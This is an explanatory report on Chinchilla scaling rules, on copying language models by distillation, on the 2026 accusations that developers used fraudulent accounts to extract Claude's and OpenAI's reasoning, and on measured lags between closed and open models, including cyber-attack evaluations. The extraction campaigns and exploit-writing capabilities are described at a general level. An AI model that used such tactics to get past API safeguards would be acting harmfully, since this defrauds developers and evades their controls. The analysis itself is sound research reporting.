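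Researchers now often apply the rule in quite different conditions. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) warns that 20 tokens per parameter may not be the best ratio for its own models, which have a newer design and use a different tokenizer and dataset. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) finds that a study that trains its models at only a few ratios can't reliably predict what happens at others, and that 13 of the 24 published designs it examined fell below its threshold for coverage. DeepMind's first set of experiments should be less vulnerable because it varied each model's training length by a factor of 16.

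Most developers now deliberately use far more text than the rule recommends. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) gives figures for 257 models. Among dense models, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for those with fewer than 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for 10 to 100 billion. This is consistent with DeepMind's finding, which concerns only training compute. Like Meta with LLaMA, these developers accept less efficient training in return for a model that is cheaper to run. Czech and colleagues say that developers still often train their largest models near the compute-optimal ratio, so errors in estimating that ratio can be expensive.

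### What the loss data can't show about Chinchilla

Outsiders have corrected DeepMind's formula and confirmed its main rule, at least for small models, without using Chinchilla. The runs they recovered involved models with up to about 16 billion parameters. They know only the size, compute and loss for each run, so their work doesn't show how Chinchilla responds to questions.

Loss is a poor guide to some of the risks listed in Chinchilla's model card, such as toxic output, so even a perfect formula for the loss would not have predicted how toxic the model's writing was. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 passages with Chinchilla and scored them for toxicity with an automatic tool. The average score was 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher, although Chinchilla was clearly better at predicting text.

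DeepMind also tested whether Chinchilla could work out which person a pronoun referred to in sentences about different occupations. When the right answer went against a gender stereotype, Chinchilla was correct 76.7% of the time for female pronouns and 62.5% for male ones. Gopher had scored 66.7% and 59.2%, so the improvement was much larger for female pronouns. Without access to the model, outsiders can't try new sentences, look at its mistakes or test for other kinds of bias. DeepMind stressed that its tests were not comprehensive.

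Researchers could run such tests on a rebuilt Chinchilla, but the results might not apply to the original. For example, OPT-175B's biases differed from GPT-3's even though the two models had similar benchmark scores.

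## Experiments on copying a model from its outputs

For anyone trying to replicate them, the biggest practical difference between Chinchilla and a model such as GPT-3 is that GPT-3 can be distilled, by training another model on answers from its API.

To copy a model, a developer collects prompts, records the answers of the source model (the teacher) and trains a second model (the student) on the pairs. The student is usually a language model already trained on ordinary text, so the teacher's answers only have to improve it. A developer that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher computes for every possible next token, but an outsider normally gets only the text.

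*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of students with fewer than 1 billion parameters, uses a convenient measure of success:

share of the gap closed = (student after training − student before) ÷ (teacher − student before)

A student that learns nothing scores 0%, one that equals its teacher scores 100%, and one that gets worse has a negative score.

### Copies of ChatGPT in 2023

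In March 2023, a Stanford group popularized this kind of copying with a model called Alpaca. The group fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 family model. The answers cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. In a blind comparison by the project's own students, Alpaca won 90 times and OpenAI's model 89 times. Other groups soon claimed similar results, and some people in the industry concluded that companies with closed models would soon lose their advantage.

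Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned three models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. They didn't need the API, because users had already posted enough conversations online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

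On benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and academic subjects, however, the student models did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. The table shows their accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google, on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training data from ChatGPT | LLaMA-7B | Gap closed | LLaMA-13B | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
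| Broad mix of conversations | 10% | −50% | 15% | −45% |
| 6,000 similar questions and answers | 22% | 36% | 27% | 64% |

The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before training and 81% after the most training, compared with 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One student's comparison of two machine-learning methods had the same layout as ChatGPT's answer but was completely wrong, and crowd workers with no expertise could easily miss such errors. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* reports a similar result three years later. Its student closed 92% of the gap in summary length but only 12% of the gap in faithfulness to the original text.

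Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, and that a thousandth as much text from a teacher model can't make up for a weak base model. They expected a better base model to help much more than extra imitation data. As limitations, they noted that ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions during training, which would inflate its scores, and that they had tried only simple ways of choosing prompts.

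The students did pick up one useful trait from ChatGPT, its habit of declining some requests, which made them less toxic. Whether distilled models lose their safeguards, as Anthropic warns, therefore depends on which outputs the copier collects. For example, someone who collects only answers to programming tasks gets few refusals to train on.

### Training on worked reasoning

Results improved greatly in 2025, when developers began distilling models that write out long reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from a mathematics competition, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 itself scored 79.8% and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 63.6%.

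As a control, DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, without giving it R1's reasoning. That version scored only 47.0%. Training a small model on a strong teacher's reasoning worked much better than putting it through a version of the teacher's own training.

DeepSeek owned the teacher model, so it had the full reasoning and could throw out bad examples. In the same month, a Stanford-led project called s1 showed that outsiders could do something similar with another company's model. The group collected reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on just 1,000 questions and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on it. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours. The student's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, closing 70% of the gap to Gemini's 60.0%. However, the test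 had only 30 problems, so each one was worth 3.3 points.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) separates the effect of a teacher model's reasoning from that of its answers. Its experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student and three commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as teachers. The table gives the student's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

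| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The difference between the second row and the last three strongly suggests that reasoning helps on the easier problems. A student trained only on answers probably learns to answer at once, which a small model can't do reliably when a problem takes several steps. On MATH, the reasoning added between 1 and 5 points. The starting scores may understate the untrained student's ability. Meta reported 77.7% on GSM8K for its instruction-tuned version of this Llama model, so the untrained student was probably failing to work through the problems or to give its answers in the expected form. Some of the 50-point jump may come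 from fixing those failures.

Better starting models also help explain the progress since 2023. Meta trained LLaMA-13B on 1 trillion tokens, while Alibaba used up to 18 trillion for the Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek and the Stanford-led group used as students. A thousand worked solutions can teach a model little new mathematics, but they can get it to use what it already knows. This agrees with Gudibande and colleagues' view of fine-tuning. Their student models failed mainly on facts, and practice in reasoning cannot supply a date or name that a model never learned.

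### Can a student equal its teacher?

These experiments are strong evidence that distillation can improve a model, but much weaker evidence that it can make a student match its teacher. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student came within about 7 points of R1 on AIME, but on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 62.1% to R1's 71.5%. That student was also already a strong model before DeepSeek trained it on R1's outputs.

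The student's size can set a limit that more data doesn't remove. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes a teacher made from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which software called between 3 and 85 times on each problem. The student was the same model, trained on records of those calls. The teacher nearly always improved with more calls, but the student showed no clear trend. More examples, longer training and adjusting all the student's parameters still left it below the teacher, while a student with 4 billion parameters overtook the teacher.

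A stronger teacher isn't always better. In one chemistry experiment in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student learned from a 14-billion-parameter teacher. One of the student's three scores rose by 6.48 points, but the other two fell by 3.92 and 4.96. A small student may learn less from a much stronger teacher, a problem researchers call the capacity gap. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) finds that the problem is real but often smaller than the benefit of a stronger teacher, partly because such a teacher supplies more usable training data. It recommends first checking that the student does better than it did before distillation.

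A large company with its own strong base model is therefore much better placed to match a leading model than a university with a small one. The company has already paid for the most expensive part of training, and distillation may save it much of the later work of teaching the model to reason, write code and use tools. The disputes of 2026 are about those abilities.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI" and other American companies. DeepSeek had not publicly commented later that month, according to Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*

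In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Much of the traffic concerned coding and the use of software tools. Some of it went beyond copying answers. For example, DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade other answers, and such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It said that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

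The reported numbers then grew quickly. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's September report named seven companies and put Alibaba's total at more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists over 23 million for Moonshot in the same three months, 12.1 million for DeepSeek in two weeks of July and 3.4 million for Zhipu in June and July. The other three companies were Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic said Alibaba had used Claude's reasoning to fine-tune three generations of its Qwen models.

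OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt in July to obtain the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, which had proved valuable in experiments. The company counted 16,000 suspicious requests from over 4,000 users during two days of heavy activity and linked a core group to Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many requests succeeded, which models they targeted or how many of the users were connected to Moonshot.

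In July, Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs. Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, the former head of a SenseTime research institute, who defended distillation as a common industry technique and said Anthropic was trying to hold back Chinese competitors. Distillation is common, as Anthropic acknowledges, but that doesn't answer the charge that the companies used false accounts and broke the terms of service.

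In October, The Information reported, citing anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would confirm this. Similar answers from two models don't prove that one learned from the other.

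US government agencies have also accused six Chinese companies of distillation, so the claims no longer come only from competitors. Even if every attribution is right, the number of exchanges doesn't show how many a company used for training or how much its model improved. The s1 project got a large gain from 1,000 examples, while Gudibande and colleagues got almost none from tens of thousands of conversations. Anthropic wrote in February that the accused companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, a claim that helps its case for US limits on chip exports. Testing that claim would require training the same model with and without Claude's outputs and comparing the two. Only the accused companies could do that for their own models, and they have little reason to publish the result.

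### Followers without a teacher

Withholding a model prevents copying from its outputs more completely than any safeguard on an API. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic says its new defences cut the extraction of Claude's reasoning by 90% to 99%, though the company expects copiers to keep adapting. A withheld model has no customer accounts to misuse and no users who post their conversations online. Anyone trying to replicate it has to work from papers, do their own research or learn from a different model.

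Meta's researchers used the first two when they matched Chinchilla with LLaMA. ByteDance gave up the third in 2023, when its founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that progress would be slower, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). ByteDance is not among the seven companies Anthropic named. The ban suggests that ByteDance's managers expected distillation to save time, but it doesn't show how much.

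The third option also limits what a developer gains by withholding a single model. Outsiders can't train on GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI sells the versions before and after it. A developer may also use a withheld model to train one that it sells, as companies routinely do with their larger models. Outsiders who distil the model on sale would then get some of the withheld model's abilities.

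## Measured delays between closed models and open equivalents

A case history gives the delay for one model, usually one that somebody badly wanted to match. Since 2023, researchers have had results from enough models on the same tests to estimate a typical delay. Most of these researchers study how long open-weight models take to catch up, because weights cannot be recalled once released.

### How researchers compute a lag

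One way to measure the delay is to count the months between a closed model's release and the release of the first open-weight model that scores as high. An average of these delays leaves out closed models that no open model has matched yet, and those may have the longest delays. Another way is to start from an open model and count back to when the best closed models were at its level.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, measures the lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). Google had released Gemini 3 Pro 153 days earlier, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind by this measure. If no better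 open model came out, the lag would pass six months by 28 May. A daily average includes this increase between releases, which a comparison made only on release day would miss.

Because the scores are uncertain, Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. Under this lenient rule, which a model can pass while probably being worse, the average lag was four months. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the lag was six months.

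The size of the gap supports the longer figure. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gain takes about 7 months (8 ÷ 14 × 12).

Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The increase to four months is weak evidence that open models are falling behind, because the later period lasted only five months and one late release could account for the increase. Individual lags vary widely. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. DeepSeek-R1 came out four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model but didn't fully match it.

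### The lag depends on the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models on cyberattack tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. It also ran them on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

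AISI concluded that the open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. This range slightly understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag. In the simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models on cyber tasks even when it was new.

The measured lag for the other model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, varied with the test. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that its score on a general index matched that of a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The lag was four months on AISI's short tasks and nearly seven in the simulated attack. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

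| Test | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Artificial Analysis's general index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 months; 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
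| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test | Open-weight models, September 2026 | About 7 months |

The last two rows come from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research on the subject. The cyber figure dates from October 2026. In the furniture test, models reason about photographs of people's progress in building IKEA furniture.

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, and says the results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Edwards and Emberson note that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Public benchmarks therefore probably understate how far open models lag.

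### Why matching gets cheaper

A follower needs less compute than the original developer did because training methods improve, developers learn to choose better data, and followers can sometimes distil the original. Researchers call the combined effect algorithmic progress and usually express it as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. Epoch AI suggests that, despite the name, most of this progress may come from better data.

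Many estimates of algorithmic progress are close to a factor of 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three that range from about 3 to 4, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated a factor of 6, with a range of 1 (no progress) to 50.

The highest estimate, also from December 2025, is specifically for catching up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* takes a series of scores on a general index and finds the least compute any model had used to reach each score by a given date. For each score, it fits a line through those points to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median across the scores was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60.

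The results varied widely between scores. At one score the requirement halved each year, while at another it fell by a factor of 30,000. A reader objected that including Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which used a lot of compute for their ability, made later models look too efficient. Excluding them lowered the weighted average to 44 but left the median at 16. Later developers may also have tuned their models to the tests. The analyst forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

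Some of the lower estimates cover only the first stage of training, whereas MIRI's includes later stages and distillation. The table shows how much of the original compute a follower would need at each rate.

| Yearly factor | After four months | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69% | 33% |
| 6 | 55% | 17% |
| 16 | 40% | 6% |
| 60 | 26% | 2% |

Even at the fastest rate, matching a model after four months takes a quarter of its compute. For a leading model, only a well-funded company can afford that. A year or two later, many more groups could do it.

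If the compute needed for an equal score fell by a steady factor of 3 a year from March 2022 to December 2026, matching Chinchilla's score would take about 1/185 of the original compute. By the earlier method, that is roughly 2,200 H100-hours, or $7,000 at $3 an hour. The calculation extrapolates a long way from an average, and a model trained with so little compute might lack much of Chinchilla's factual knowledge. A faithful rebuild would not benefit from this reduction, because it has to use DeepMind's 2022 method.

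### The months before an announcement

All these lags start from the day a closed model becomes public, but its developer may have had it for much longer. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it internally for six months and announces it in July. An outside group releases an equal model in November. The measured lag is four months, but the company had the capability for

6 + 4 = 10 months

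before the public could get an equivalent. If the outside group had also finished its model two months before releasing it, the company's lead over that group was eight months.

Delays can be longer when counted from the end of training instead of from publication or release. DeepMind finished Gopher a year before describing it, so LLaMA-65B came 14 months after the description but about 26 months after Gopher was finished. OpenAI has said that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it.

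Developers can also benefit from a model during this time. For example, OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model had produced hundreds of manuscripts by October 2026. Such evidence is patchy because companies rarely publish when their staff started using a model.

Some withheld models are missing from the statistics. Epoch AI lists an "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind as unreleased, with no index score. Edwards and Emberson leave out models with too few public results, and they note that leading companies don't always release their best models. If a missing model is better than anything on sale, open models look closer to the closed frontier than they are.

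### How soon others matched Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave only about 40 organisations access, citing the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

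OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. On 30 April AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. No earlier model had completed it. GPT-5.5 also did better on a range of shorter tasks. A difference of one run in ten could easily be luck, so GPT-5.5 seemed to have matched Mythos Preview within a month.

OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response, because sixteen days is far too short to develop such a model. The two companies must have been working towards similar abilities at the same time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's related conclusion that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

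Later tests suggested that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview less closely than it had first appeared. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some evaluators had used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to write working exploits, into a single scale. On that scale, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% range: three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). In a second simulated attack by AISI, the April version succeeded in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

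GPT-5.5 was a credible match for the early version of Anthropic's model, but probably not for the released version. The first full match is harder to date. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity in September, so OpenAI had quite likely caught up within five months, but a company's own risk rating is a poor substitute for a direct comparison.

Open-weight models took longer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out in June, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then overtook GLM-5.2. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint test by CAISI and AISI.

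In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, initially available only to selected security partners. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, and beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Epoch AI had already concluded that CyberGym scores were too close to the maximum to separate the best models. On ExploitBench, a harder test of writing exploits, GLM-5.3 trailed both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

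Epoch AI's October estimate puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Since GLM-5.3 launched in August, that would make it comparable to the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced. On this evidence, open-weight models had not matched Mythos Preview six months after its announcement. They could still be dangerous. In another Epoch AI study, GLM-5.3 created working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

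### Did small models find the same flaws?

AISLE, which sells AI security tools, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much cheaper models could already do part of what Anthropic had shown. It gave eight small or cheap models the function containing a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, one of Anthropic's main examples, and all eight found the flaw. One, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had been available since August 2025, eight months before Mythos Preview.

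Critics quoted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* pointed out that finding a flaw in a selected function is much easier than finding it in an entire operating system. Fort had also told the models what the function did and which values came from the network. The critics also pointed to false alarms. When Fort ran six models three times each on the corrected code, they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs. At that rate, a scan of 1,000 safe functions that looked equally suspicious would produce about 670 false alarms.

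The models were also less consistent on harder tasks. Only one fully explained Anthropic's second example, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. None produced Mythos Preview's method of attacking FreeBSD, which split an oversized attack program across 15 separate requests. Some produced other methods, but Fort did not test whether they worked.

AISLE answered the main objection with a tool that searches whole codebases. Its *System Over Model* reports that the tool repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw with models as small as gpt-oss-20b. This is better evidence, but AISLE has a product to sell and the flaw was already known. Outsiders could check few other examples because Anthropic withheld details of more than 99% of the flaws it had found until developers could fix them.

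Results from Anthropic's partners don't settle the matter either. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned.

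Small models could recognise some flaws as well as Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it. Mythos Preview's lead was much clearer in turning flaws into working attacks. A single lag figure for "cyber" combines these two skills.

### Copying, distillation and independent discovery

The lag between a closed model and its open equivalent doesn't show whether the open one was copied. In Epoch AI's data, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2, almost exactly the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three months earlier. DeepSeek used about an eighth of the estimated compute, and most of that had gone into the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, which came out two months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek could have learned from Claude during the later training, or the two companies could have reached the same level independently.

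Lags also can't show whether restricting a model spurs others to match it. If the Mythos restrictions had done so, open models might have caught up faster on cyber tasks afterwards. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, and Epoch AI estimated six to seven months for the later GLM-5.3, so there is no sign of a speed-up. But the tests differ, and developers may need more than a few months to respond. A fair comparison would need two equally capable models, one restricted and one widely available. GPT-5.5 is the closest match for the widely available model, but OpenAI also reserved its less restricted cyber versions for vetted users.
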